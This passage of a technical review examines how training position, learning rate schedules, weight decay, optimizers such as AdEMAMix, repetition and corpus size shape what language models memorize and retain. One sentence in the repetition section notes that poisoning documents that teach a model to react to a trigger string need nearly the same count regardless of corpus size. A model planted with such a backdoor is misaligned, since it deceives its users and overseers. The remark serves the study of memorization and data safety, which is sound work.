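The little evidence on bunching copies together does not suggest that it improves retention. Schwarzschild and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which takes both images and text, to find buttons and input fields on a screen, and showed it each canary twice. They varied the gap between the two appearances while keeping the second within the same window. Canaries with 125 steps between appearances had a higher median exposure than those with 16, in all three windows they tried. The learning rate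 was falling, so a wider gap also meant a higher rate at the first appearance, which may account for the difference. Tirumala and colleagues found that spacing out repetitions barely changed their forgetting baseline. Neither experiment resembles inserting 256 copies in a quarter of a pretraining run, but neither suggests that density produced the Hubble result.

The learning rate is harder to rule out as an explanation, because in the timing runs it rises to 0.0004 over the first 5 per cent of training and then falls to 0.00004 along a cosine curve.

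By the start of the last quarter of training, the learning rate has fallen to about 0.0001, a quarter of its peak. The model therefore learned the last-quarter texts from comparatively small updates, yet it retained them best. A window of 12,000 steps is too wide to show whether texts from the final steps, where the learning rate is lowest, are retained less than texts from just before them.

### Patterns in models that nobody altered

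Biderman and colleagues tested whether the position of a sequence in Pythia's ordinary training data affects whether the model memorizes it. A strong effect would let developers reduce memorization by reordering their data. They compared the number of memorized sequences per batch with a Poisson process, which models events that occur independently and at a constant average rate. It fitted very well for the 12-billion-parameter model, both with the original corpus and with a deduplicated version. They concluded that order has little influence on memorization.

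A good fit of this kind rules out a strong trend more easily than a mild one. Suppose batches contain 10 memorized sequences on average, but the rate rises steadily from 8 at the start of the run to 12 at the end. The variance of the counts would be 11.3, compared with 10 for a constant rate. The two distributions would look similar, even though the last batches would contain 50% more memorized sequences than the first.

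Lesci and colleagues use a more sensitive measure and do find a trend in the same suite. The model reacts more strongly to an early batch than to a late one, but retains less of the early batch at the end of training. Of the studies that don't insert documents, this one comes closest to the Hubble experiment. Wei and colleagues also cite *Towards More Realistic Extraction Attacks* (More, Ganesh and Farnadi, 2025), which found that data from the end of training are more likely to be extractable.

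The main evidence on the other side comes from Leybzon and Kervadec (2024), in *Learning, Forgetting, Remembering*. They prompted 112 checkpoints of OLMo's 7-billion-parameter model, spaced 5,000 steps apart, with the first 32 tokens of about 1.2 million documents from its training data. They counted a document as memorized if the checkpoint produced the next 32 tokens exactly. Of these documents, 44,559 (3.7 per cent) were memorized at one or more checkpoints, 26,423 at the last checkpoint, and 1,127 at every checkpoint after the untrained one.

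Leybzon and Kervadec then checked how many of the 26,423 texts the model could recite at each checkpoint. Over the first fifth of training, the number rose by an average of 666 per checkpoint. After that it rose by an average of 87 per checkpoint until the last one, when it rose by 4,177. Half of the texts were first recited within the first 6 per cent of training, and texts memorized early were more likely to stay memorized. Leybzon and Kervadec conclude that memorization is highest at the beginning and the very end of training, and they tentatively advise developers to put sensitive data in the middle.

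The jump at the end results from how Leybzon and Kervadec selected the texts. A text counts as recited only if the model reproduces 32 tokens exactly, so a change in one token can turn a success into a failure, and many texts switched between the two 15 to 20 times. If one selects the texts that a particular checkpoint recites, its neighbours will always recite fewer of them. The second-to-last checkpoint recited 84 per cent of the texts selected at the last one. Leybzon and Kervadec acknowledge in a footnote that the same jump appears at whichever checkpoint one selects, and that it does not indicate anything special about the last one.

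The early rise is real, but it concerns when the model became able to recite a text. The paper does not include data on when the model was trained on that text. Its advice assumes that texts memorized during a stretch of training come from that stretch's data, but its sample is a fixed set of documents from the whole corpus.

### How a text can be early and late at once

If the texts OLMo ends up reciting are spread evenly over its run, as Biderman and colleagues found for Pythia, the model had read only about 6 per cent of them after 6 per cent of training. Yet it could already recite half of them, so it must have been able to recite most of that half before it reached the sampled copies. The alternative is that OLMo memorized the opening stretch of its corpus at many times the rate of the rest. Someone could check which is true using the published data order.

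Eichin and colleagues found a similar pattern in Pythia when they looked at sequences that the finished 1-billion-parameter model reproduces verbatim. By step 10,000 of 143,000, the model could already produce more than 80 per cent of the tokens in these sequences, nearly twice the share for the comparison groups. They take this to mean that memorization develops alongside basic language ability, or even before it, and not only afterwards.

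A model can sometimes recite a text this early because the text is easy to predict. A model that has seen a few thousand software licences can continue another one correctly, and it will keep that ability for as long as licences remain common in the data. The text then looks as if the model memorised it early and never forgot it, even though its position in the corpus made no difference.

Repetition can also make early memories seem more durable than they are. If a notice appears 20 times at random points in the run, the first copy comes on average about 5 per cent of the way through and the last about 95 per cent, so the notice is both an early and a late document. A model could forget it after every copy and still recite it at most checkpoints, including the final one, because new copies arrive so often. A researcher who records only when the model first recited the notice would conclude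 that early memories last.

Leybzon and Kervadec infer that the corpus contains few duplicates because removing them shrank their sample by only 0.2 per cent. But they took 500 documents from each of the corpus's 2,418 files, and a file holds on the order of a billion tokens. If a sampled text has copies elsewhere in the corpus, those copies will almost always lie outside the sample. The small reduction is therefore weak evidence of how often OLMo saw the texts again.

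The Hubble design deals with both problems. The same texts go into every window, so the early ones are no easier than the late ones, and because existing copies were searched for, the model is unlikely to train on the texts again after the window closes. Without those repeats, texts from the first quarter did not last. The persistence of early memories is therefore weak evidence for placing texts early, even if it accurately describes which texts a model still reproduces.

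These findings lead to different advice on where to place sensitive data. Wei et al. and Lesci et al. recommend putting it early so that the model forgets it. Biderman et al. also suggest the beginning of the run, but because developers then have a better chance of noticing any memorization before training ends. The recommendation to use the middle has the least support, because it rests on when the model became able to recite texts. Developers who want the model to retain a document should do the opposite of what Wei et al. advise and place it late, or keep repeating it until late in the run.

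### Late canaries in fine-tuning

Recency also matters in supervised fine-tuning, where a developer trains a finished model on example requests and answers. Schwarzschild and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, to rewrite emails in a formal style, and included eight copies of each of 64 canaries in the training data. Moving the copies from the first fifth of training to the last raised the median exposure from 3.26 to 6.80 bits. The learning rate was constant, and the relative spacing of the copies stayed the same.

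They report that a canary with few copies very late in training can leave a stronger trace than one with far more copies earlier. The number of copies still matters. When the copies were spread evenly over the run, the same model's median exposure was about 4 bits with eight copies and reached the maximum of 13.29 bits with 16. In that case, doubling the number of copies raised exposure more than moving all the copies to the end.

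Schwarzschild and colleagues limit their claims to fine-tuning, and there are good reasons not to apply their numbers to pretraining. The model has already been pretrained when it sees the first canary, and the loss is computed on the answer but not the request. The canaries also make up far more of the data than they would in pretraining. In the experiment with GPT-OSS-20B, where late placement raised exposure to its maximum under a constant learning rate, 64 canaries with eight copies each account for 5 per cent of about 10,000 examples, and for roughly a quarter of the examples in the fifth of the run that contains them. That run lasts 313 steps, so only about 250 remain after the earliest window, compared with 36,000 in the Hubble experiment.

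## How do the optimizer and the learning rate decide which part of a run is retained?

A finished model usually retains the most from a stretch late in the run, but before the learning rate gets close to zero. Documents in the last steps hardly change the weights, and the model forgets much of what it learned from early documents as training continues. The position of this stretch depends mainly on the learning rate schedule and weight decay, and researchers can estimate it before training begins. Their estimates apply to AdamW, the optimizer most developers use for pretraining, and are more reliable for the position than for the amount retained.

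### AdamW weights as an average of past updates

At each step, AdamW shrinks all the weights by a small fraction (weight decay) and adds an update that depends on recent gradients:

θₜ = (1 − ηₜλ) θₜ₋₁ + ηₜuₜ

Here θₜ is the weights after step t, ηₜ is the learning rate at that step, and λ is the weight decay coefficient. The update direction uₜ is a running average of gradients divided by the square root of a running average of squared gradients, negated to lower the loss.

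Wang and Aitchison (2024) noticed that this is the formula for a moving average. If we write αₜ for ηₜλ and xₜ for uₜ/λ, it becomes

θₜ = (1 − αₜ) θₜ₋₁ + αₜxₜ

Suppose α is 0.1 at every step. After one step, the weights consist of 0.9 of the starting weights and 0.1 of the first update. The second step multiplies both parts by 0.9 and adds 0.1 of the second update. After three steps the mixture is

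0.729 × starting weights + 0.081 × x₁ + 0.09 × x₂ + 0.1 × x₃

and the four numbers add up to 1. Every further step takes another tenth off everything already in the mixture. At the end of a run, the update from step i therefore has the coefficient

cᵢ = ηᵢλ · ∏ (1 − ηⱼλ), where the product covers all steps j after i

The factor ηᵢλ is the update's initial share, and the product is the fraction of it that remains after later weight decay. Jagielski and colleagues explain forgetting with a single-number model of the same form, with 2η in place of ηλ.

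In practice α is far smaller than 0.1. With a constant learning rate of 0.0003 and a weight decay of 0.1 it is 0.00003, and an update's coefficient falls to 37 per cent of its initial value after 1/(ηλ) steps, or about 33,000. Dividing this number by the length of the run, T steps, gives the AdamW timescale:

τ = 1/(ηλT)

With these settings, τ is 0.33 in a run of 100,000 steps, so the average spans about a third of the run. In a run of a million steps, τ is 0.033. If the learning rate varies, η is its peak value.

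As the learning rate falls, later updates get smaller coefficients, and weight decay shrinks the earlier ones more slowly. When weight decay is weak or the run is short, the product stays near 1, so the coefficients follow the learning rate schedule. This fits the results of Schwarzschild and colleagues, who found that early canaries left the strongest trace in short fine-tuning runs with cosine decay.

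In runs that short with a constant learning rate, however, the late canaries were retained best even though the coefficients would all be nearly equal. So something other than weight decay must also erase early updates.

### The finished model's loss on its own training data

Bergsma, Dey and Hestness (2025), in *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs*, compared the coefficients with what models actually retain. They trained a model, ran the finished model over its training batches in their original order, and recorded the loss on each batch. The result is the training re-evaluation curve:

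L(t) = loss of the finished model on the batch from point t of the run

The loss on early batches is about the same as on unseen text. It reaches a low point later in the run and, if the learning rate decays to zero, rises again at the end. All batches are random samples from the same corpus, so this curve would be flat if the model retained them equally. Lesci and colleagues' estimates for the last Pythia checkpoint form the same kind of curve, but Pythia has only one set of training settings. Bergsma and colleagues varied the settings and computed 578 curves, for models with 111 million to 3.9 billion parameters.

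For a given type of schedule, the timescale τ largely determined the curve's shape. Changing τ through the batch size, the learning rate or the weight decay had the same effect. A longer timescale moved the low point earlier. The curves of a 111-million-parameter model and a 3.3-billion-parameter model nearly coincided when τ and the number of training tokens per parameter were the same, although the larger model took about 1,000 times as much computation. Changing the momentum, or even switching it off, hardly affected the shape.

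Increasing the training tokens per parameter from 20, which is about the most efficient use of a fixed amount of computation, to 1,280 moved the low point slightly later and made it shallower. A document's position therefore makes less difference to the loss in a small model trained on a very large corpus.

The coefficients explain the late part of the curve better than the early part. In one experiment the learning rate repeatedly fell to zero and rose again. The model retained nothing measurable from the points where the rate was zero and more from the points in between, as the coefficients imply. But the early dips in the loss were much shallower than the coefficients would suggest. Bergsma and colleagues therefore added a factor that depends on t, the fraction of the run completed:

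predicted shape = 1 − c(t)^p · t^m

On this scale, 1 means that the model does no better on a batch than on forgotten text. They set p to 0.5, because changing it had little effect, and fitted m as a power law:

m = C · (tokens per parameter)^μ₁ · τ^μ₂

A larger m keeps the predicted curve near 1 for longer before it dips. The fitted m was larger for short timescales and for more tokens per parameter.

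They fitted the power law to 111-million-parameter models and used it to predict the curves of larger ones. The correlation between the predicted and measured curves was about 0.98 for every larger size up to 3.3 billion parameters. With one fixed value of m for all runs, it was still 0.84 at 610 million. These correlations test the predictions of where in a run a model retains more or less, but not of how much it retains, because a correlation doesn't depend on the height and depth of the curves.

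### Why early updates count for less than their coefficients

Bergsma and colleagues propose that an update can stop being useful while it is still part of the weights. Each batch has its own loss surface, which is the loss on that batch as a function of the weights. Training on the batch moves the weights towards a nearby low point on that surface. Thousands of steps later, the weights are elsewhere on the surface, and the nearest low point may lie in a different direction.

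They illustrate this with a single weight and plain gradient descent. Let θ* be the value of the weight that would suit the batch best at the end of training, and r·θ* the value that suited it best when the model saw it. The finished model's loss on the batch is then

½h · (contributions of all other batches + (c·r − 1) · θ*)²

where h is the curvature of the loss surface and c is the batch's coefficient. If r is 1, the best value has not moved, and a larger coefficient brings the last term closer to zero. If r is 0, the update makes no difference. If r is negative, the update now pushes the weight the wrong way, and a large coefficient does more harm than a small one. In Jagielski and colleagues' account, by contrast, the best value stays where it is and the randomness of later examples hides the document's effect.

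The factor t^m does not strictly follow from this argument. Bergsma and colleagues write the movement of the best value as the sum, over the rest of training, of the learning rate times the curvature. That sum shrinks as t increases, whereas t^m grows. The power law can therefore only describe how much of an update's usefulness survives the movement, and they chose it because it fits.

The better evidence comes from comparing two 3.9-billion-parameter models with the same data, learning rate schedule, weight decay and batch size, and hence the same coefficients. One started from random weights and the other from a checkpoint already trained on about 900 billion tokens. The pretrained model's curve followed the coefficients closely, while the randomly initialized model's curve did so only near the end. This suggests that early pretraining documents fade largely because the network is still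 changing so much, and that documents at the start of continued pretraining fade much less for this reason.

The coefficients alone can mispredict retention, as the Hubble timing runs show. If their weight decay was 0.1, a common setting, τ was about 0.5, and an update from the middle of the first quarter had about three times the coefficient of one from the middle of the last quarter. But Wei and colleagues found that documents inserted in the last quarter were retained better than those inserted in the first. Including the factor t^m reverses the prediction. With p = 0.5 and m = 1, the dip is four times as deep in the middle of the last quarter as in the middle of the first. So weight decay probably explains little of the forgetting in a run as short as Hubble's.

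### A worked example

Suppose the learning rate falls in a straight line from its peak to zero, without warm-up, and τ is 0.1. At point t the learning rate is (1 − t) times its peak. The weight decay still to come adds up to

10 · ∫ (1 − s) ds from t to 1 = 5(1 − t)²

A product of many factors just below 1 is close to the exponential of minus their total shortfall, so later weight decay leaves exp(−5(1 − t)²) of the update. With p = m = 1, which keeps the arithmetic simple, the relative weight of a document at point t is

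(1 − t) · exp(−5(1 − t)²) · t

| Run completed | Learning rate, 1 − t | Left by weight decay | Factor t | Relative weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.017 | 0.10 | 0.002 |
| 25% | 0.75 | 0.060 | 0.25 | 0.011 |
| 70% | 0.30 | 0.638 | 0.70 | 0.134 |
| 95% | 0.05 | 0.988 | 0.95 | 0.047 |

The average weight over the whole run is 0.060. A document at the 25 per cent point has less than a fifth of the average weight, and one at the 70 per cent point has more than twice the average. The early document loses most of its weight to weight decay. A document at the 95 per cent point loses almost none that way, but the model trains on it at a twentieth of the peak learning rate. It still has about four times the weight of the document at 25 per cent.

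Bergsma and colleagues' exponents weight the positions differently. Their p of 0.5 takes the square root of the coefficient, which reduces the differences between positions, while a larger m favours the end of the run. The next table gives the predicted dip as a percentage of its maximum. The value m = 3 is only an example, because the fitted m varies from run to run.

| Run completed | Coefficient alone | p = 1, m = 1 | p = 0.5, m = 1 | p = 0.5, m = 3 |
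|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8% | 1% | 4% | 0.1% |
| 25% | 23% | 8% | 16% | 1.5% |
| 70% | 100% | 98% | 94% | 66% |
| 95% | 26% | 34% | 65% | 84% |
| Best point | 68% of the run | 74% | 79% | 88% |

In all four versions, the best point to insert a document is in the last third of the run, and the first quarter has little weight. The versions differ over the last few per cent, where a document could have a quarter of the maximum weight or most of it.

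The coefficient alone peaks where 1 − t equals the square root of τ, which is 45 per cent of the way through the run for τ = 0.3 and 83 per cent for τ = 0.03. Training on ten times as much data with the same learning rate, weight decay and batch size reduces τ to a tenth, which makes the peak narrower and moves it towards the end of the run.

In theory, a developer could choose a schedule that makes the curve flat, so that the model retains every part of the run equally. The learning rate would have to fall very steeply from early on to offset the factor t^m. Bergsma and colleagues point out that such schedules have produced worse models in earlier work. They argue that some forgetting is desirable because early updates lose their usefulness.

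### Moving code and mathematics to different parts of a run

A low loss on the batches from one part of a run doesn't prove that a developer should put valuable data there. Bergsma and colleagues tested this with 30 models of 610 million parameters, each trained on 50 billion tokens. For each model, 45 billion tokens came from a general mix without text from the code-hosting site GitHub, and 5 billion came from a mix with 30 per cent GitHub text. Across the models, they tried putting the code-rich tokens in each tenth of the run under each of three learning rate schedules, then measured the loss on code-rich text that the models had not seen.

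Under all three schedules, the best tenth of the run for placing the code was the one where the re-evaluation curve was lowest. This is clearest with step decay, which holds the learning rate at its peak for the first 70 per cent of the run and then drops it to a hundredth of that peak. The best place for the code was before the drop, but someone going by the ordinary training loss would probably have put it after, because the loss on new text falls quickly there.

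That choice is wrong because an update just before the drop starts with 100 times the coefficient of one just after it, and it keeps almost all of this advantage because little weight decay follows. If τ were 0.1, even an update from the midpoint of the run would end up with 13 times the coefficient of the last update.

When the learning rate fell linearly to zero, the last tenth of the run was the best position, although the curve turned upwards in the final steps. Five billion tokens fill a tenth of this run, so the test could not measure the final steps separately from the rest of that tenth. If a smaller set of documents fell entirely within the final steps, the model would retain little of it.

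Spreading the code-rich tokens evenly over the run lowered the loss on code more than concentrating them in any single tenth except the best one. A developer who doesn't know which tenth is best therefore risks a worse result by concentrating documents in one. Every placement gave a lower loss on code than training on the general mix alone. The best placement for code also raised the loss on general text the most, because the code displaced general data when that data would have been most useful.

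The second test used a model of 3.9 billion parameters that had finished pretraining on 900 billion tokens, with the learning rate ending at zero. Bergsma and colleagues raised the rate again and continued training for 18 billion tokens. During this phase they inserted 1.3 billion tokens rich in mathematics, either in the middle (starting at step 1,980 of 3,303) or at the end. They tried peak learning rates of 10, 3 and 1 per cent of the original peak. At each rate, inserting the tokens in the middle gave a lower loss on unseen mathematical text than inserting them at the end.

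The differences were small, as expected, since the inserted text made up only 0.14 per cent of the model's training text. Each combination of placement and learning rate had only one model, so the main evidence for the result is that the three comparisons agree. Inserting the same text about 97 per cent of the way through the original pretraining worked as well as the best continued run.

Bergsma and colleagues also use their curves to explain a result from Llama 3. Its developers trained the models on the practice problems of a mathematics test at the very end of pretraining, which helped the 8-billion-parameter model considerably and the 405-billion-parameter model not at all. For the larger model, this phase covered 40 million tokens, or about three steps, with a learning rate that started at 0.0000008 and ended at zero, so the model could hardly have retained anything from it. But the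 larger model may also have had little left to gain from such problems, and nobody has repeated the run with the problems placed earlier.

### A deeper dip does not always mean a better model

The re-evaluation curve ranks positions within one run but is a poor guide for comparing runs with different optimizer settings. In the 610-million-parameter tests, one schedule ended at a tenth of the peak learning rate instead of zero. Placing code in the last tenth of that run gave a lower loss on unseen code than many placements in runs where the learning rate decayed to zero, even though its re-evaluation loss was higher.

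In the 3.9-billion-parameter model, the highest learning rate in continued pretraining gave the deepest dip but also the worst loss on unseen mathematics. Even with the text in the better position, the model did worse on mathematics than before the extra training. At every learning rate, the curve for ordinary text matched the loss on the inserted mathematical text almost perfectly, so the dip did correspond to retention of the inserted text. But at the highest rate, this retention did not carry over to other mathematical text.

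Bergsma and colleagues suspect that a high learning rate makes the model memorize particular passages, while a lower one preserves more general structure, but they did not test this. Their curve measures how well a model remembers the text it saw, not how much it learned from that text.

The coefficients also leave out indirect effects. They measure what an update adds to the final weights, but an early update also changes the gradients of every later batch. Bergsma and colleagues cite an attribution study by Wang and colleagues (2024), which tried to trace such effects and found that data from the warm-up phase have a high impact. Bergsma and colleagues' own curves, which they offer as a check on such methods, show almost no trace of early batches. But the two measures may not conflict, because a batch can influence the course of training without the model retaining its content.

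### A bound from weight decay

Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, use only the product part of the coefficient. Between steps t₁ and t₂, weight decay leaves this fraction of an update:

w = ∏ (1 − ηⱼλ), where the product covers the steps after t₁ up to t₂

They prove that w is at most ε once the number of steps reaches

ln(1/ε) / (λ × average learning rate)

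At an average learning rate of 0.0001, a weight decay of 0.1 removes 99 per cent of an update within about 460,000 steps. The proof covers the update, not what the model remembers. Bordt and colleagues suggest that a model forgets an example at least as fast as weight decay shrinks the example's update, so the fraction of the update that remains would be an upper limit on retention.

One experiment tested this on a 124-million-parameter model that had trained on benchmark questions repeated up to 144 times. Training continued from the same checkpoint with four weight decay settings. Stronger weight decay made the model forget so much faster that the run with the strongest setting lasted 120 steps, while the run with the weakest, 0.1, lasted 62,500. At all four settings, the measured effect of the questions fell faster than w.

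The limit is often far above what a model retains. Without weight decay, w stays at 1, but the model still forgot most of what it had gained, only somewhat more slowly. In the Hubble runs, on the same assumption about weight decay as before, w for an update at the end of the first quarter is still 0.53 when the run ends, although the model had not memorized the texts from that quarter. A w close to zero is therefore a reason to expect that a document has been lost, but survival can't be predicted from a high w.

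Anyone can calculate w from a published schedule. Bordt and colleagues estimate that w falls to about zero for the first 40 per cent of OLMo-7B's training, and for the first 10 per cent of Llama 3 405B's if its weight decay was 0.1. They describe this analysis as heuristic. Their experiments used only test questions, and they warn that models may forget random strings or unique personal details at a different rate.

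### Batches injected under two optimizers

The coefficients imply that a different optimizer could change how long a document lasts. Pagliardini, Ablin and Grangier (2024), in *The AdEMAMix Optimizer*, provide direct evidence of this. AdamW's momentum is a short average in which the last six or so gradients carry half the weight. AdEMAMix adds a much slower average to it:

update direction = −(fast average + α × slow average) / √(average squared gradient)

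In the slow average, the last 6,930 gradients carry half the weight. This average is multiplied by α (not the α of the derivation above), which is between 5 and 10 for language models. In the fast average, a batch's gradient has a weight of 0.1 at first and almost none after 50 steps. With α = 8, its multiplied weight in the slow average starts at only 0.0008 but takes 6,930 steps to halve. Summed over all steps, the gradient contributes eight times as much through the slow average as through the fast one. The optimizer therefore keeps applying a batch's gradient to the model's parameters for thousands of steps after the model has seen the batch.

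To measure forgetting, Pagliardini and colleagues removed one batch from the training data and trained one model with AdamW and another with AdEMAMix. They then resumed training from various checkpoints, this time inserting the batch, and compared the loss on it with that of the model that never saw it. With AdamW, the loss fell sharply and soon rose again. With AdEMAMix, it fell less abruptly and rose more slowly, and the gap between models that had and hadn't seen the batch was larger at the end of training. With both optimizers, models remembered the batch better when it was inserted later.

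Bergsma and colleagues found that momentum hardly matters, which seems to contradict this result, but they varied the settings of a single average. The longest average they report covers roughly 1,000 steps, a tenth of the span of AdEMAMix's slow average. They also compared the shapes of the curves, whereas Pagliardini and colleagues compared how much of the gain remained.

Slower forgetting did not make the models worse. A 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with AdEMAMix on 101 billion tokens performed about as well as one trained with AdamW on 197 billion. Old gradients can evidently remain useful for a long time if the optimizer also responds quickly to new ones. Bergsma and colleagues' view that models need to forget some early updates could still be right, since models trained with AdEMAMix also forget. Pagliardini and colleagues warn that retaining old gradients for so long could be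 a drawback when the data change suddenly.

The replication by Bordt and Pawelczyk covered only AdamW, so the comparison between the two optimizers still rests on the original experiment.

In the same training run, Bordt and Pawelczyk also tested the effect of position by adding random noise to the numerical representation of some training texts and later checking whether the model's gradients on the clean texts still lined up with that noise. At a false alarm rate of 1 per cent, they detected noise added late in the run more often than noise added early, though detection stayed above chance throughout. The method also detected texts that the model had seen only once, which an ordinary loss-based membership test did not. A single early document can therefore leave a detectable trace even when the average loss on batches from the same part of the run has returned to the control's level.

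## How do repetition and the size of the corpus change what is retained?

A model retains more of a text when it sees more copies, and less when the same copies are spread further apart in a larger corpus. Larger models need fewer copies. Researchers have confirmed this for book passages, biographies and test questions. Documents that teach a model to react to a particular trigger string seem to be an exception, because the number of documents needed hardly changes with corpus size.

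### Why the size of the corpus should matter

Suppose a text appears n times at even intervals in a run of T steps, every copy raises its log probability by the same amount g, and what is left of these gains adds up. At the end of the run the total is roughly

total = g · (n / T) · [R(1) + R(2) + … + R(T)]

where R(t) is the retainability after t steps. If the model never forgot anything, R would always be 1 and the total would be g · n, however large the corpus. Only the number of copies would count.

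According to the straight line that Chang and colleagues fitted to their invented facts, a gain disappears after about 25,000 steps, and the sum in brackets levels off at a value of about 2,700. In any longer run, the total depends only on n / T, the number of copies per step, so the same number of copies in a corpus five times as large leaves a fifth of the trace. Under the power law that matches this line at 250 and 2,500 steps, old copies always contribute a little, and the larger corpus leaves 62 per cent of the trace.

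The calculation ignores the learning rate schedule and assumes that the hundredth copy adds as much as the first. It is still useful because it links two questions that researchers usually study separately: how fast a model forgets, and whether what it retains depends on the number of copies of a text or on their share of the corpus.

### The same texts in a corpus five times as large

Wei and colleagues measured the effect of corpus size in the main Hubble runs. They trained eight models, covering every combination of two model sizes (1 and 8 billion parameters), two corpus sizes (100 and 500 billion tokens), and data with or without the inserted texts. The smaller corpus is the first fifth of the larger one. Both contain the same inserted texts with the same numbers of copies, so they make up a fifth as large a share of the larger corpus. For a text with 256 copies, the average gap between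 copies is about 190 training steps with the smaller corpus and 930 with the larger one.

On nearly all tests, memorization rose more slowly with the number of copies in the larger corpus. Wei and colleagues call this dilution and recommend it as a way to protect sensitive data. They plot the results without listing the values, so the size of the drop can't be compared precisely with the predictions above. Forgetting does explain why there was a drop, because the last 12,000 steps contain about 64 of the 256 copies in the short run but only 13 in the long one.

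The table shows the effect of model size for models trained on 500 billion tokens. It gives a score for how well a loss-based attack separates inserted texts from similar texts that the models never saw. As before, scores run from 0.5 (guessing) to 1 (perfect). The passages come from little-read books, and the biographies describe invented people.

| Copies | Passages, 1B model | Passages, 8B model | Biographies, 1B model | Biographies, 8B model |
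|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.520 | 0.539 | 0.506 | 0.538 |
| 4 | 0.504 | 0.556 | 0.557 | 0.652 |
| 16 | 0.552 | 0.732 | 0.696 | 0.897 |
| 64 | 0.730 | 0.996 | 0.928 | 1.000 |
| 256 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The attack detects passages with 16 copies in the larger model about as well as passages with 64 copies in the smaller one, and the biographies show nearly the same ratio. A model with seven times as many parameters therefore needs about a quarter as many copies for a similar result. Scores near 0.5 are weak evidence of retention, because the attack scored between 0.486 and 0.545 on an 8-billion-parameter control model that was not trained on any of the passages. The 0.539 for a single copy could therefore be chance.

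Some of what the models learned from the biographies was not specific to any one of them. Models trained on the inserted texts gave a higher probability than the control models did to biographies that were never inserted, presumably because all the biographies follow one template.

Wei and colleagues found that a book's popularity made no noticeable difference to how well 1-billion-parameter models memorized its passages, and only a slight difference for 8-billion-parameter models. They had expected models to memorize passages from popular books better, since other documents are more likely to discuss those books, and related text elsewhere in the corpus could work like extra copies.

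### Reworded copies

In two further models, with 1 and 8 billion parameters and 100 billion training tokens, Wei and colleagues worded every copy of a biography differently, and did the same with questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. GPT-4.1 mini wrote the paraphrases, and a program rejected any biography that left out one of the person's details.

When the prompt contained the whole biography except for one detail, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on identical copies always picked the right detail from a list, while the model trained on paraphrases did so 89 per cent of the time. When the prompt contained only the person's name, the paraphrase model did better, at least for biographies with many copies. Wei and colleagues conclude that a model remembers content better from varied wording and exact text better from identical copies. This goes further than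 Chang and colleagues' result, in which reworded passages only caught up with identical ones after about 1,100 steps.

The advantage depended on model size and on the type of question. The researchers could extract none of the missing details from the 1-billion-parameter paraphrase model when it had to write them itself instead of choosing from a list.

Paraphrased test questions did not help. Both models answered the original MMLU questions at chance level, possibly because models trained on 100 billion tokens can hardly do this kind of test. The 8-billion-parameter control model scored 28 per cent, where guessing gives 25, so models with this much training may be unable to carry an answer over from one wording to another. With 500 billion tokens the control model scored 54 per cent, but there is no model trained on paraphrases for that long to compare it with. Paraphrased questions can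 help a stronger model. Bordt and colleagues cite Yang and colleagues (2023), who used them to raise the accuracy of a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model by more than 20 percentage points.

Training on exact copies of test questions can also fail to help a model answer them in a different format. WinoGrande tests whether a model can identify which noun a pronoun refers to. Hubble models trained on WinoGrande questions in one format did worse on those questions in another format than on questions they had never seen.

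### Test questions repeated up to 144 times

Bordt and colleagues separately varied the number of copies, the model size and the amount of training data. They trained models with 124 million to 1.6 billion parameters from scratch and inserted questions from seven benchmarks, with the correct answers, at random points in the data. Each question appeared 4, 12, 32 or 144 times (the paper also gives 36 instead of 32). They held out another 10,000 questions as a control. Before inserting the questions, they removed near-duplicates, because in all seven benchmarks some questions repeat others or give away their answers.

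They express the length of a run in multiples of the Chinchilla amount, which is 20 training tokens per parameter. For models trained on exactly that amount, the accuracies in per cent were:

| Parameters | Not inserted | 4 copies | 12 copies | 32 copies | 144 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42.2 | 48.1 | 56.9 | 80.7 | 96.5 |
| 350 million | 44.7 | 55.7 | 69.9 | 89.2 | 95.5 |
| 774 million | 49.2 | 64.8 | 81.3 | 93.0 | 96.1 |
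| 1.6 billion | 52.1 | 67.6 | 82.3 | 91.9 | 95.4 |

The largest model trained on 13 times as much text as the smallest, yet it gained 16 points from four copies, while the smallest gained 6. A larger corpus doesn't reduce the effect of the copies if the model grows with it.

For a fixed model size, the benefit of repetition shrank sharply as the corpus grew. In the 124-million-parameter model, 12 copies raised accuracy by 18 points at twice the Chinchilla-optimal amount of data, but had no measurable effect at 15 times the optimal amount. If the gain were proportional to the number of copies per step, it would have fallen to about 2 points, which would be hard to detect. The power law from the calculation above predicts a gain of nearly 10 points. The result therefore fits a proportional decline better than the power law, although accuracy need not change in proportion to log probability.

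In these runs, copies appeared until the end of training. To test what happens when they stop, Bordt and colleagues inserted all of them between the first and second Chinchilla multiple of a 124-million-parameter run, then continued training on ordinary text. After one further multiple, or 2.5 billion tokens, the model still did better on every group of inserted questions than on the control questions. After five further multiples, or about 12 billion tokens, even the questions with 144 copies no longer had an advantage.

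The difference in loss between inserted and control questions disappeared only when the later text was new. When the model trained repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, the difference settled above zero. This may explain why Tirumala and colleagues, who trained for many epochs on a corpus of that size, found that forgetting levelled off.

Bordt and colleagues also continued training from two OLMo checkpoints after inserting four copies of each question from four benchmarks. The smaller model, with about 1 billion parameters, gained 15 points and lost 96 per cent of this gain within 1 per cent of the remaining training. The 7-billion-parameter model gained 17 points and lost 87 per cent of it in 25,000 steps. By then, its gain was no longer significant on two benchmarks and was about 2 points on the other two.

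The measurements on the larger model extend about 16 times further than those of Chang and colleagues, who used the same model. Their last checkpoint had seen a similar amount of text, and extrapolating its line for copied sentences gives 11 per cent of a gain remaining after 25,000 steps. A power law fitted to that line at 250 and 2,500 steps gives 19 per cent. The measured figure of 13 per cent is closer to the line, which suggests that the extrapolation is roughly correct over this distance. However, it can't establish which curve is right, because it measures accuracy on test questions rather than the log probability of invented facts.

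When Bordt and colleagues gave the larger OLMo model 5.9 times as many tokens as the smaller one, matching the ratio of their parameter counts, the two models' forgetting curves nearly coincided. This fits the results for models trained on the Chinchilla amount. A higher number of training tokens per parameter, more than a larger corpus as such, seems to dilute the effect of a fixed number of copies.

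### Evenly spaced copies

The spacing of the copies also mattered. By chance, some questions had mostly early copies and others had mostly late ones, so Bordt and colleagues sorted the questions by the average position of their copies. The gain was largest for questions whose copies were spread as evenly as possible over the run, smaller for those with mostly late copies, and smallest for those with mostly early copies.

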